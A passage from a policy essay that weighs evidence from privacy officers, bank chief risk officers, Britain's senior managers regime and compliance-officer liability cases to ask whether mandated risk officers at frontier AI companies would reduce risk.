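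The evidence for the model is thin, as Schuett acknowledges. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors, 75% said their organisation used it, but he found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. Some research covers internal audit alone. In a survey of 37 audit chiefs at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of other units did, but this measures only perceptions. Schuett also reports the criticism, which applies directly to a CRO, that risk staff may not realise they see only what the first line chooses to show them.

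He warns against dividing responsibility among several executives because each may feel less responsible. But the success of diversity committees suggests that sharing responsibility can work, at least when members come from different departments and can change what happens there.

Few AI companies seem to have appointed an executive risk officer voluntarily. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' published safety plans, and the median score was zero both for having such an officer and for having a central risk function. Only Anthropic scored above 25% for having the officer. A company might have an officer whom its plan doesn't mention, but the scores suggest that a mandate would make many companies appoint one for the first time.

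Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would require something close to this. Each large developer would have to publish a safety framework that names the corporate officer "primarily responsible" for carrying it out and complying with it. The company would also have to certify that it was complying. An attorney general could seek penalties for serious violations after giving the company 30 days to fix them.

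Outsiders would then know whom to ask, which neither California's SB 53 nor the White House accord ensures. But the proposal does not give the officer a budget, a reporting line to the board or protection from dismissal. A company could name its head of research, who would be accountable for the framework but could hardly check research independently. Anthropic already had a suitable officer by December 2025, so the requirement would mainly affect its competitors.

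Some of the benefits that privacy officers described should carry over to AI. The rules are vague and the technology changes quickly, so executives may defer to an officer who understands both. A professional community would be harder to build, because only a handful of companies train the most capable models. The companies might still share methods for preventing misuse, since a disaster at one would hurt them all.

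The biggest difference is that an AI risk officer might need to ask the company to delay its most important release while its rivals went ahead, whereas diversity staff and privacy officers mostly changed how a firm hired people or designed a product. Even the influential German DPOs had no power to insist on anything like such a delay. One told Bamberger and Mulligan that the business was "relatively free to decide also against our recommendations".

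## The case that an officer is a symbol or a licence to take risks

A company that can overrule its compliance officer may still benefit from having one, because the appointment makes the company look law-abiding. Some critics think many officers do little else for their employers. Others, who studied American banks in the years around the 2008 financial crisis, argue that appointing an officer can make a firm behave worse.

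### How a structure comes to stand in for compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman (2016), in *Working Law*, asked why American workplaces were still so unequal fifty years after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. She concluded that courts had come to accept employers' anti-discrimination policies and diversity offices as evidence that the employers were obeying the law, even when they still failed to hire or promote minorities. Waldman (2020), in *Privacy Law's False Promise*, sets out her theory in six stages:

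1. A legislature passes a vague law. The Civil Rights Act bans discrimination at work but does not define it or tell courts how to recognise it.
2. Professionals inside companies decide what the law means. Personnel managers and in-house lawyers concluded that their job was to reduce the risk of lawsuits, which is not the same as reducing discrimination.
3. They set up visible structures, such as a written policy, a complaints procedure or a diversity officer. Other firms copy these as professionals swap ideas.
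4. The company starts to apply the law through these structures. An employee with a complaint takes it to the diversity officer, who works for the employer, and then perhaps to an internal panel that looks like a court but offers few of a court's protections.
5. The company uses the structures to defend itself. Some employees give up, and the lawsuits that remain turn into arguments about whether the complaints procedure was good enough.
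6. Judges defer to the structures. At first they merely mention that the employer has a diversity officer. Later they treat this as relevant evidence, and eventually some treat it as sufficient.

Supreme Court decisions on sexual harassment contributed to this. In 1986 the Court suggested that a better grievance procedure could have strengthened an employer's case. In 1998 it created a defence for employers that had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, if the employee had unreasonably failed to use the employer's procedures. Employers then had a good legal reason to set up a procedure whether or not it reduced harassment.

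The theory allows that some compliance structures work. An employer can give its diversity officer real authority, and a written policy can be a first step towards changing how staff behave. But Edelman argues that a court learns very little from knowing only that an employer has such an officer.

Evidence against the most pessimistic reading of her theory comes from Kalev and colleagues, who found small gains after workplaces hired full-time diversity staff. But the gains for black managers were smaller at federal contractors. We would expect this if some contractors had hired diversity staff mainly to satisfy the government, though the study cannot show that they did.

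### Why a company might fake compliance

In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), the law professor Kimberly Krawiec put more weight on incentives. In many areas of American law, a company faces less liability, or none, if it had an "effective" compliance programme when an employee broke the rules. But companies can easily copy the outward signs of an effective programme, and after an offence a judge has trouble telling a real one from a copy.

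Reducing fines for companies that have compliance programmes can make it profitable to break the law. Suppose a company can make $10 million from an illegal practice, with a 25% chance of being caught and fined $60 million. The expected fine is $15 million, so the company would expect to lose $5 million. Now suppose a $1 million compliance programme would halve any fine without stopping the practice. The expected fine falls to $7.5 million, and the company would expect to make $1.5 million after paying for the programme.

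A weak compliance programme may not even benefit shareholders. Krawiec points out that managers may keep one because they gain from the misconduct while others bear most of the losses.

Honest companies pay for this system too. Any large company will have some employees who break the law, and courts are harsh on a company whose compliance programme is less extensive than its competitors', so even a well-run company has to keep expanding its own. By one estimate that Krawiec cites, American companies were spending $200 million to $300 million a year on diversity training, with mixed results.

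Krawiec accepts that most managers sincerely want to prevent violations. Her article is about codes of conduct and compliance programmes in general, so it doesn't show how much difference an officer makes within a programme.

Krawiec's argument is strongest where the law rewards a company for having the right structure. The European code of practice for AI does this, because a company with the recommended structure is presumed to comply. The AI Office could question the presumption, but it would have the same difficulty as the judges Krawiec describes in telling whether the executive had any influence.

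### Privacy officers who tick boxes

Waldman thinks privacy law is going through Edelman's stages. The GDPR and US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settlements with companies leave a lot for firms to interpret, including much of what a privacy officer should do. He interviewed privacy staff, lawyers, engineers and compliance software vendors, and attended industry conferences.

Many of these people described compliance as a way to protect the company. Of 13 compliance professionals he interviewed, 11 agreed with an executive who said, "we document everything so we have a log when someone comes after us". A former Google employee remembered a manager saying, "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead".

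The GDPR requires companies to assess the risks to people before they process data in certain ways. In *Ari Waldman Interview*, Waldman told the privacy scholar Daniel Solove that two companies he observed had reduced these assessments to a small chart on engineers' desks. One company told its engineers to "just check 'no'" in every box. The privacy staff and lawyers who had written the form said they had to make things easy for engineers who didn't understand privacy.

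Regulators sometimes accept this kind of evidence. A settlement with the FTC required Google to submit regular outside assessments of its privacy programme. In the first, from 2012, the assessor concluded that Google's controls were working well enough, and according to Waldman the only evidence was Google's own statements. He also writes that Facebook could lie to the FTC in its assessments because they relied on attestations from its own officers. In a system like this, the officer's word reassures the regulator, so a weak or dishonest officer could be worse than none.

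Waldman describes many privacy officers as committed people who have to choose which decisions to contest, and he doesn't think that most are cynical. A former chief privacy officer told him that "we really serve two masters: the regulators and our bosses". An officer who objected too often could expect the chief executive to stop consulting the privacy office on important decisions.

Even an officer whom the chief executive trusts may have little effect on the product. In *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), Bamberger and Mulligan were fairly optimistic after interviewing leading chief privacy officers. For *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), Waldman also talked to engineers. Many of the engineers made privacy decisions case by case and put speed and efficiency first. They also saw privacy more narrowly than the officers did, mainly as a matter of which choices to offer users.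 The two accounts can both be accurate, because Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed senior people at unusually good companies.

Waldman's interviews are good evidence that box-ticking happens and that well-meaning people take part in it. They can't show how common it is, or whether customers would have had even less privacy without privacy officers. Al Gidari, a privacy lawyer quoted in Axios' *The privacy smokescreen* (2019), called it "a false conclusion" that assessments aren't working. Solove also disagrees with Waldman about the overall value of privacy programmes. He considers them generally good but accepts that they have serious faults.

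Waldman has become more pessimistic. In 2020 he still hoped that better law could help privacy officers. Several had told him that they wanted specific rules, and one said it would be much easier to argue for privacy if they could tell executives that the law left no choice. By the time he spoke to Solove about his 2021 book, he thought that no internal programme could hold a company to account. He wanted regulators to monitor companies directly and judge them by their products. He has also argued, in *Privacy, Practice, and Performance*, that when a company hires a chief privacy officer, it signals to other companies that privacy law consists of hiring one.

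### Chief risk officers and risky derivatives

Critics of symbolic compliance mostly expect an officer to have too little effect, but Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) argue in *The Hazards of Expert Control* that chief risk officers made things worse.

After Enron and other corporate scandals, the US government introduced several measures to curb risk-taking, including the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act did not require banks to have a CRO, but many banks promoted their risk experts to executive rank to show they were taking the new rules seriously. The three sociologists tracked the derivatives holdings of the 157 largest US banks from 1995 to 2010. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a share price or an interest rate.

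Banks with a CRO were substantially more likely to use the riskiest types of derivative, according to the University of Toronto's account of the study. These were swaps, in which two parties exchange payments such as fixed and variable interest; credit derivatives, which pay out if a borrower defaults; and options that banks traded directly with each other or with clients instead of on an exchange. The other party to such a contract may fail to pay, and the bank may be unable to get out at the price it expected. Banks with a CRO were no more likely to use futures and forwards, which are older, simpler agreements to buy or sell something later at a fixed price.

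This difference between types is the most persuasive part of the study. If banks with CROs had simply been growing faster, or had favoured derivatives of every kind, they would probably have used more futures and forwards too. The examples of individual banks are less persuasive. Figures in Newswise (2017) show that JP Morgan's credit derivatives grew more than twentyfold between 2002, when it promoted a CRO, and 2008. But the whole credit derivatives market was growing very quickly in those years, so JP Morgan might have expanded about as much without a CRO.

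Pernell and her colleagues propose two causes. The first is that the risk experts no longer saw their job as keeping risk low. Banks had turned to them during the crises of the 1980s, but in the boom of the 1990s executives saw less need for them. The experts responded by presenting themselves as able to raise profits by earning the highest return for a given amount of risk. An expert who thinks this way will see a wide safety margin as a waste of shareholders' money.

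Suppose a bank can survive a loss of $100 million, and its risk model predicts that its investments would lose $60 million in a very bad year. A cautious chief risk officer might keep the investments as they are. One who wants the highest return might add derivatives until the predicted loss reached $100 million, and could truthfully say that the bank was within its limit. If losses then turned out 50% worse than the model predicted, the bank would lose $90 million and survive under the cautious officer, but lose $150 million and fail under the other.

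Sociologists had found that compliance experts tend to exaggerate legal dangers, because a frightened employer gives them more power. UC Irvine's *Be Careful What You Regulate* (2015) summarises a talk in which Dobbin argued that chief risk officers (CROs) instead advertised their ability to comply with the law while taking their banks to "the edge of the risk cliff". But CROs' aims varied. Mikes's *Risk Management at Crunch Time* describes some who wanted to advise on important business decisions and others who wanted to build risk into how the bank measured performance.

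The second proposed cause is moral licensing. Psychologists use the term for behaving worse after a good deed because you feel you have earned it, as when someone orders dessert after going to the gym. Pernell and her colleagues suggest that something similar happens in organisations, and that trading-desk managers watched their own risks less carefully once their bank had done the responsible thing and appointed a CRO.

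Pernell also gives a simpler explanation for the managers' behaviour, which is that they may have thought risk was now somebody else's job. This would be fairly harmless if the CRO checked their trades thoroughly, since the bank would only have moved the work to another office. But it would be dangerous if the CRO was also looking for ways to use more derivatives, because then nobody would be limiting the bank's risk.

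CROs were not the only influence on these decisions. *The Rise of Risky Derivatives* (Dobbin, 2016), an earlier paper on the same subject, also points to chief executives and fund managers. And many Canadian banks appointed CROs before the crisis but had far less trouble with derivatives. Pernell calls this a puzzle and wonders whether Canadian CROs had different aims, or whether chief executives and big investors controlled them better.

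### Doubts about the bank study

The banks may have hired CROs because they were already planning to take more risk. A bank that has decided to build a large credit derivatives business needs someone who understands those products, so it might hire a CRO this year and expand the next. The data would look the same even if the CRO had urged caution throughout. The result for futures and forwards doesn't rule this out, because a bank with such a plan would expand in the new products and not in the old ones.

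Pernell can reply that banks were reacting to new laws, which had nothing to do with any one bank's plans. This only partly answers the objection, because every large bank faced the same laws but decided for itself whether and when to appoint a CRO. So we can't learn much from Pernell's study about forced appointment. The closest evidence on that is in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk*, which studied the Dodd-Frank rules and found no effect from requiring a CRO.

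Holding derivatives is also an imperfect measure of failure, because a bank can use a swap to protect itself against a rise in interest rates. The usual way of counting derivatives, by the value of the underlying assets, also overstates the risk. A bank with an interest-rate swap on $100 million loses only about $1 million a year if rates move against it by one percentage point. If it holds two swaps that cancel each other out, both still count towards the total.

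Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, used an outcome closer to failure and got a more encouraging result. Over the same years, 1995 to 2010, US banks with stronger and more independent risk management went on to have less tail risk (the risk of extreme losses). The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because Pernell and her colleagues looked at whether a bank had a CRO, and some banks may have appointed one without giving the post much independence.

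The evidence for licensing is weaker than the evidence that derivatives increased. The sociologists inferred licensing from what banks held after appointing a CRO. They did not observe traders becoming less careful, and a CRO who promoted derivatives could have produced the same pattern without changing traders' attitudes. Distinguishing between these explanations would require data from the trading desks, such as how often managers turned down risky trades before and after the CRO arrived.

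### What each criticism predicts for AI companies

Suppose a law made every frontier AI company appoint an AI risk officer. The table shows what each explanation would lead us to expect.

| Explanation | Change in the company's conduct | Effect of making the officer stronger | Signs to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officer is a symbol | Little or none | Conduct improves, if the company lets the officer use the power | Similar job titles and documents everywhere, few releases delayed or changed, regulators who cite the officer's existence as proof |
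| The officer wants the highest return for the risk allowed | More risk, up to the limit | Conduct gets worse | Models released with smaller safety margins, bonuses for the officer that depend on releases |
| The officer's presence makes others less careful | More risk from research and product teams | Uncertain, since an impressive officer may reassure people more but also catch more | Fewer checks by the teams themselves after the appointment |

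The column on strength matters most to anyone drafting a law. If officers are symbols, legislators should give them a budget, a reporting line to the board and protection from dismissal. If officers have the wrong aims, those provisions would give more power to the people causing the problem. A legislator who believed the bank study would worry more about how the company chose and paid its officer.

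An AI company could also change its limits more easily than a bank. Regulators set banks' capital rules, whereas California's law lets an AI company write its own thresholds for when a model counts as dangerous. An officer who wanted to speed up releases could argue for a higher threshold and then accurately report that every model was below it.

Some findings would count against these criticisms. It would be hard to call the officer a symbol if companies began to delay or redesign risky models after a law made them appoint their first officer, while similar companies not covered by the law carried on as before. If engineers kept testing as thoroughly as they had before the appointment, it would seem unlikely that having an officer gave them licence to take risks.

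An average effect of zero would be harder to interpret. The officers might have done nothing, or they might have caught some dangers while the engineers around them became careless and missed others. A company could find out which by planting faults in its models and counting how many the engineers caught before and after the officer arrived.

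## The case that enforcement and personal liability do the work

A company can safely ignore its compliance officer if regulators rarely catch violations and fines are small. Some people therefore think that companies obey the law mainly because they fear punishment, and that officers achieve little without that fear. The German privacy officers' accounts support this view, since they reported gaining influence only after fines rose and companies had to disclose data breaches. In a survey by the campaign group noyb, many DPOs also expected fines to influence their employers.

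A fine on the company may not deter the person who makes the decision. Suppose a manager will earn a $200,000 bonus for launching a product on time, but the launch would break a safety rule. If there is a 10% chance that regulators find out and fine the company $50 million, the expected fine is $5 million, but shareholders would pay it and the manager would keep the bonus. At the same rate of detection, a personal fine of $1 million would cost the manager $100,000 on average, which is still less than the bonus. If the chance of detection rose to 30%, the average cost would be $300,000, and the manager would do better to wait.

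A compliance officer could help by making detection more likely, or by warning the manager in writing so that the manager could not plead ignorance later. Neither would help much if nobody outside the company ever checked. Someone who takes this view can accept that officers are useful, but would set up inspections and penalties first.

### Random safety inspections in California

The best evidence for enforcement comes from workplace safety. Inspectors usually visit after an accident or a complaint, so they tend to inspect dangerous workplaces. Injuries often fall after a visit anyway, because a more ordinary year tends to follow a very bad one. But from 1996 to 2006, California's safety agency, Cal/OSHA, also chose some workplaces in hazardous industries to inspect at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and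 Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen.

Inspections cut annual injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injury claims by 26%. If both estimates are right, the average cost per injury also fell by about 18%. Levine (2012) testified to Congress that there was evidence the fall in injuries lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied.

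The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims instead of from the accident logs that employers must keep, because inspectors often tell companies to keep fuller logs. As an example, Levine noted that the injury rates reported by very large manufacturers more than doubled after federal regulators fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping in the late 1980s.

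The researchers detected no loss of jobs or sales at inspected firms, although the estimate for sales was consistent with anything from an 8.4% fall to an 8.8% rise. The financial benefit is also uncertain. Harvard Business School announced an average saving of $355,000 per firm in *New study shows that workplace inspections save lives, don't destroy jobs* (2012). Six weeks later, Levine used newer data on the cost of injuries to estimate the saving at roughly $230,000 over five years. The saving in workers' compensation alone was about $33,000. The larger figure depends on national estimates of medical costs and lost earnings.

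The study was not quite a randomised trial. The researchers did not know which firms Cal/OSHA had included in its random draw, so they chose their own comparison firms from the same industry and region. Inspectors could also skip some of the workplaces on their list. For these reasons, a US Department of Labor review rated the causal evidence as moderate. But injuries had followed similar trends in the inspected and comparison firms before the inspections, which makes other explanations less likely.

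It is less clear that fear of penalties caused the improvement. Levine suggested that firms might have fixed a particular violation, learned something from the inspector or become more aware of safety. A good safety officer could provide information and raise awareness without the power to fine anyone. But the comparison firms also knew that an inspector might visit them, so the study probably understates the overall effect of enforcement.

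California already required employers to name someone responsible for preventing injuries, so the inspections presumably helped at firms that had such a person. A law making each of these firms appoint a safety officer would have to cut injuries by about 9% to match one random inspection. The firms had 34 employees on average, so the inspection would almost certainly cost less than the officer's salary.

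### Britain's accountable managers

Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime is meant to put pressure on the executives who make the decisions, whereas an inspection puts pressure on the firm as a whole. The regime followed a parliamentary commission's 2013 report on the country's banks. Hickman (2022) writes in *Is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime Changing Banking for Good?* that all the commission's witnesses agreed that bank culture needed to change. The commission concluded that senior bankers had escaped blame for the financial crisis by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making".

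The regime has covered banks since March 2016, insurers since December 2018 and most other financial firms since December 2019. Each firm gives the regulators a statement of responsibilities for every senior manager, so that after a failure the regulators can see who was in charge of what. These managers include the chief executive, the heads of finance and operations, and the chairs of important board committees. They also include the heads of risk and compliance, so the regime makes the overseers accountable along with the people they oversee.

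Senior managers are liable for a breach in their area only if they did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) explains that the regulator may consider how large and complex the firm is, and whether the manager delegated work to suitable people and monitored them. (The PRA, or Prudential Regulation Authority, is the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers.)

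Regulators have punished few people under these rules. In 2018 they fined the chief executive of Barclays, Jes Staley, about £642,000 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB, about £82,000. He had not taken reasonable steps to oversee a supplier before a failed computer migration in 2018 locked customers out of their accounts. Between the start of 2016 and late 2020 the PRA investigated 26 individuals, but most of the cases it brought were about breaches of older standards.

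Firms seldom report their own managers either. They must tell the regulators when they discipline someone for breaking the conduct rules, and in about four and a half years the PRA received 16 such reports about senior managers. The PRA supervises about 7,850 senior posts, so that is roughly one report a year for every 2,200 posts. The PRA itself thought the number looked modest.

In the PRA's survey, 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms said the regime had improved behaviour in the industry. We would expect such a remote threat to change very little if only fear of punishment mattered. The PRA says its supervisors mostly use the regime by asking which manager is responsible for fixing a problem and following up with that person. About 70% of supervisors said it had helped them hold individuals to account. Managers may behave better when they know they are responsible for a problem, even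 if they are unlikely to be fined.

The survey may also have been too flattering. The PRA advised caution because it was questioning firms that it regulates. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, adds that the sample covered less than 10% of about 1,500 institutions, though this is a smaller problem because the PRA chose a balanced sample. The Banking Standards Board, an independent body, asked bank employees whether their leaders took responsibility when things went wrong. The share who agreed rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. But the mix of employees surveyed changed over those years, and the PRA gives no figure from before the regime began.

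None of this measures how the regime affected misconduct or risk. Researchers could try to measure that by comparing the change at banks after 2016 with the change at asset managers, which joined the regime almost four years later. Insurers would be a worse comparison group because they were under a similar regime in the interim. The PRA relied on surveys, interviews and regulatory data and did not attempt such a comparison. It found that firms had cut executives' pay after nearly 400 risk events between 2014 and 2018, but it could not show that the regime had made these cuts larger or more frequent.

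The government and regulators now want to halve the burden on firms. Most of the first changes took effect on 24 April 2026, according to the FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review* (2026). HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) describes larger changes that need legislation. Ministers have since put these into a financial services bill, according to HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026). Under these changes, firms could appoint some senior managers by notifying the regulators instead of waiting for approval, and the detailed provisions on statements of responsibilities would move from statute into the regulators' rules.

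The reforms would also remove the annual certification of less senior staff from statute. Large firms told the Treasury that they had to carry out thousands of assessments every year, and several respondents said the certificate had become a formality. Their complaint suggests that rules on personal accountability can also turn into box-ticking, though firms have an interest in lighter rules. Senior managers would remain personally accountable, so the reforms will not show what happens when that liability is removed.

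The European code of practice for AI adopts part of the British approach by recommending that heads of research and product be responsible for the risks their work creates, but it gives them no personal duty to a regulator. A law that imposed such a duty would require a head of research to explain, after an incident, what they had done to prevent it. Deciding whether those steps were reasonable would be hard, because experts still disagree about how much testing a new AI model needs. Bank regulators, by contrast, have long experience of judging how a firm should supervise a supplier.

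### When the compliance officer pays

American regulators have also punished compliance officers themselves. These are some of the cases that *The Watchdogs Are Being Watched* (2018) describes:

| Officer's employer | Year | What the officer did wrong | Penalty | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoneyGram, a money transfer company | 2017 | Failed to run an effective anti-money-laundering programme or act on reports of fraud | $250,000 | Three years from compliance work at money transmitters |
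| Banamex USA, a bank | 2017 | Disregarded staff reports that the bank was not monitoring transfers properly | $70,000 | From working in the affairs of any financial institution |
| Two investment advisers that shared an outside officer | 2017 | Made untrue statements in regulatory filings | $30,000 | 12 months from the securities industry |
| A broker-dealer | 2018 | Did not investigate or report suspicious trades | $15,000 | From the securities industry, with a right to reapply after three years |

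The fines were mostly small, but a three-year ban could end a career. In 2015 the SEC's head of enforcement said the agency's cases against compliance chiefs generally involved officers who took part in misconduct, misled the SEC or wholly failed to do their jobs. Of these, only the threat of punishment for wholly failing to do the job gives an honest officer a reason to work harder.

A compliance officer's neglect is easiest to prove when the law sets specific tasks. Banks and brokers have to file reports on suspicious transactions, so investigators can check whether an officer filed them. An AI risk officer whose only duty was to "oversee catastrophic risk" would be much harder to prosecute for neglect.

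Martin found little evidence in 2015 that regulators wanted to blame compliance chiefs simply because a colleague broke the law. But she described a rule that could discourage officers from seeking power. Under US securities law, the SEC can punish a supervisor who fails to take reasonable care to stop a subordinate's violations. It is more likely to treat a compliance officer as a supervisor if the officer can hire, reward or punish people, or can stop illegal behaviour. An officer with authority therefore takes on more legal risk than one who only gives advice. The MoneyGram officer, for example, had the authority to have high-risk agents terminated, and one of the charges against him was failing to do so.

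Martin thinks an officer who controls nobody should be dismissed for doing a bad job, as other workers are, rather than prosecuted. An AI law could go further and protect officers who use their authority in good faith. Without that protection, a sensible candidate might ask the company for a post with less authority.

US prosecutors have also tried using liability to give officers more influence. In 2022 the Department of Justice began requiring in some corporate settlements that the chief executive and the CCO certify, when the agreement ended, that the compliance programme was reasonably designed to prevent and detect further crimes. The commodity trader Glencore accepted this when it pleaded guilty to foreign bribery that May. A CCO who must sign can refuse until the company fixes a problem, and prosecutors would want to know why. But the company could replace the CCO with someone more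 willing to sign, unless the settlement protected the officer from dismissal.

### The security chiefs of Uber and SolarWinds

Two cases against heads of computer security have alarmed people in similar jobs, though only the one against Joseph Sullivan of Uber ended in a conviction. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, describes the facts of his case in *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan* (2025).

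Uber hired Sullivan in 2015, while the FTC was investigating the company over a 2014 data breach. He testified to the agency about how Uber protected its data. In October 2016 hackers broke in by a similar route and downloaded the names and driving licence numbers of about 600,000 people. Sullivan and his colleagues paid the hackers $100,000 and had them sign an agreement that described the theft as security research. He told the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, about the agreement, but not Uber's general counsel. He then approved statements to the FTC that Uber's stored data was encrypted, although the breach had shown that some of it was not. In 2017 he falsely told Uber's new chief executive that the hackers had not downloaded any data.

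A jury convicted Sullivan in 2022 of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a crime. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, according to Business Law Today's *Current Month (March 2025)* (2025). The appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to its *Order List* (2026) of 29 June.

Sullivan's crime was covering up the breach, so an officer who fails to prevent an accident has little to fear from the case. The case is more relevant to incident reporting. Sullivan argued that he had no personal duty to tell the FTC anything, but Uber did, and both sides accepted that a person can be guilty of causing a company to break its duty. An AI risk officer who helped to hide an incident during a federal investigation could be in the same position. The case also shows that liability can fall unevenly,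 because prosecutors did not charge Kalanick.

The SEC's case against SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, went much further than the Uber case in one respect, because nobody accused Brown of bribing hackers to keep quiet. Hackers had broken into the company's Orion software in 2020, and the SEC sued in October 2023. *SolarWinds Dismissed* (Tannenbaum and Rudawski, 2025) describes the original allegations of fraud and poor controls as sweeping. By 2025, little remained except claims about a security statement on the company's website. Brown had not written the statement, according to Morrison Foerster's *The SEC Backs Down in Landmark Cybersecurity Enforcement Case Against SolarWinds*.

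The SEC dropped the case for good on 20 November 2025. In *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), the agency said this did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case, so other security chiefs got no clear rule from it. American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* reports that many had worried the SEC could use their routine internal assessments against them. If officers respond by putting less in writing, executives will learn less about the company's weaknesses. That would do serious harm in AI, where an officer's most useful work may be a frank memo about a model's dangers.

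### Recruitment and resignations

Officers who say they fear liability are easier to find than officers who have acted on that fear. *The Watchdogs Are Being Watched* cites a 2017 Thomson Reuters survey in which almost half of respondents called personal liability for compliance officers a continuing concern. But Brown stayed in his job at SolarWinds throughout the SEC's case, with the company's public support.

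The PRA examined whether the British regime had deterred outside candidates for senior jobs, but it had too little data to tell. Most firms told it they could still recruit the people they needed. Some had trouble hiring from information technology and digital services, although those specialists were already in high demand. AI companies would probably want risk officers from the same fields.

Applications are a little more informative. In the year to September 2020 the PRA received 1,360 applications to approve senior managers, and firms withdrew 98. The PRA had never formally rejected anyone, so some of these withdrawals may have been rejections in practice. The figures don't show how many good candidates never applied.

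### Facebook and Twitter under federal orders

The FTC's orders against Facebook and Twitter combined named officers with the threat of penalties. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken an earlier privacy order. The new order required it to appoint compliance officers whom only an independent committee of the board could remove. These officers and the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, each had to certify every quarter that the privacy programme met the order's requirements. They could face civil or criminal penalties for a false certification. An outside assessor also had to test the programme without relying mainly on what managers said.

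This made Facebook's officers much stronger than most DPOs. Even so, the FTC alleged in May 2023 that the company had failed to comply fully with the order, and said the assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in its privacy programme. Meta, Facebook's parent company, disputed the allegations. The FTC proposed tighter restrictions on the company, including a ban on new products until the assessor confirmed the programme complied. It did not propose to punish the people who had signed the certifications. So the order did not prevent the alleged failures, but the assessor's findings gave the FTC something to act on.

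Twitter's order had weaker requirements for officers and was soon tested more severely. In May 2022 the company agreed to pay $150 million for breaking an earlier order, and had to put qualified employees in charge of a new privacy and security programme. Elon Musk bought Twitter that October. Within two weeks, shortly before a report to the FTC was due, its chief privacy officer, chief information security officer and chief compliance officer had all resigned. They may have feared liability, but Twitter had also just dismissed about half its staff.

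The order still seems to have influenced the employees who remained. In 2024 the FTC's chair, Lina Khan, told Congress that Musk had instructed staff to give outside writers full access to the company's systems. She said long-serving security employees worried that this might break the order, so they had colleagues look things up for the writers instead. Khan was defending the FTC's investigation against congressional critics, and the employees might have objected even without the order. But if her account is right, a binding order helped junior staff limit what a determined owner could do, even after the most senior officers had left.

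## Banks: does a forced appointment lower risk?

After the 2008 financial crisis, US rules made a few large banks appoint a chief risk officer when most of their competitors already had one. This is the closest thing to a direct test of forced appointment. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared these banks with those that already had one and found no sign that the new officers made their banks safer. But only four banks had to appoint one, so the result is very uncertain.

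### What the rules required

The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 required publicly traded banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, added a requirement that banks with at least $50 billion in assets have a CRO. It proposed the rule in 2011, finalised it in March 2014 and gave banks until January 2015 to comply.

The rules required the CRO to have experience in assessing a bank's risks and to report directly to both the chief executive and the risk committee. The committee needed an independent chair and at least one expert in risk management, and it had to meet every quarter. A CRO at a bank that followed these rules would have had a better reporting line than many compliance officers have.

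### How the comparison worked

The study covers 94 publicly traded banks from 2005 to 2015, or 980 bank-years (one bank observed for one year). It uses the banks' filings to date each one's first risk committee and first chief risk officer (CRO). Of the 94 banks, 23 had at least $50 billion in assets both when Dodd-Frank passed and in mid-2014, when the Federal Reserve checked their size. Nineteen of these already had a CRO in 2010. The four that did not are the forced banks.

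The study then used difference-in-differences, with the 19 banks as the comparison group. Smaller banks without a CRO would have been a less suitable comparison because Dodd-Frank's other changes, such as stress tests and limits on banks' trading, applied to them differently. If these changes affected the 19 banks and the four forced banks equally, they cancel out of the comparison.

Banks had years to comply, so the researchers left out the period when a bank might have been preparing. For a bank that complied in 2012, the "before" period ends in 2010 and the "after" period starts in 2013.

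The main measure of risk was volatility, the standard deviation of a bank's daily stock returns. Investors see a bank whose shares often move by 3% in a day as riskier than one whose shares usually move by 1%. An officer who looks harder for problems does not automatically raise volatility, but the measure depends on investors noticing the risks a bank takes.

### What happened to the forced banks

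The table shows average daily volatility before and after.

| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 banks that already had a CRO | 3.2% | 1.7% | −1.5 points |
| 4 banks forced to appoint one | 2.5% | 1.3% | −1.2 points |

Both groups became much less volatile as the crisis passed, but volatility fell by 0.3 points less at the banks forced to appoint a CRO. That gap could easily be due to chance. Adjusting for differences such as size, profitability and capital widened it to 0.4 points (0.004 in the paper's units), or 23% of the median bank's volatility, and made it statistically significant. Taken at face value, the adjusted result means that forcing banks to appoint a CRO made them riskier than they would otherwise have been.

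The crisis is a more likely explanation. Volatility jumped more in 2008 and 2009 at banks that already had a CRO, so it had further to fall afterwards. With those two years excluded, the estimated effect became slightly negative and was no longer significant. The method requires the two groups to have been moving in parallel, and they clearly had not been.

Other measures of risk did not show that the rule helped either. Losses on a bank's worst days fell less at banks forced to make the appointment than at the others, but the researchers did not report the same test without the crisis years. They found no significant change in derivatives trading or in a commercial estimate of a bank's chance of default.

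They had more data on risk committees, because Dodd-Frank forced 14 banks to set one up and 38 larger banks already had one. The committees had no detectable effect on volatility. The researchers also compared banks just above and just below the $10 billion threshold and found no sudden change in risk there.

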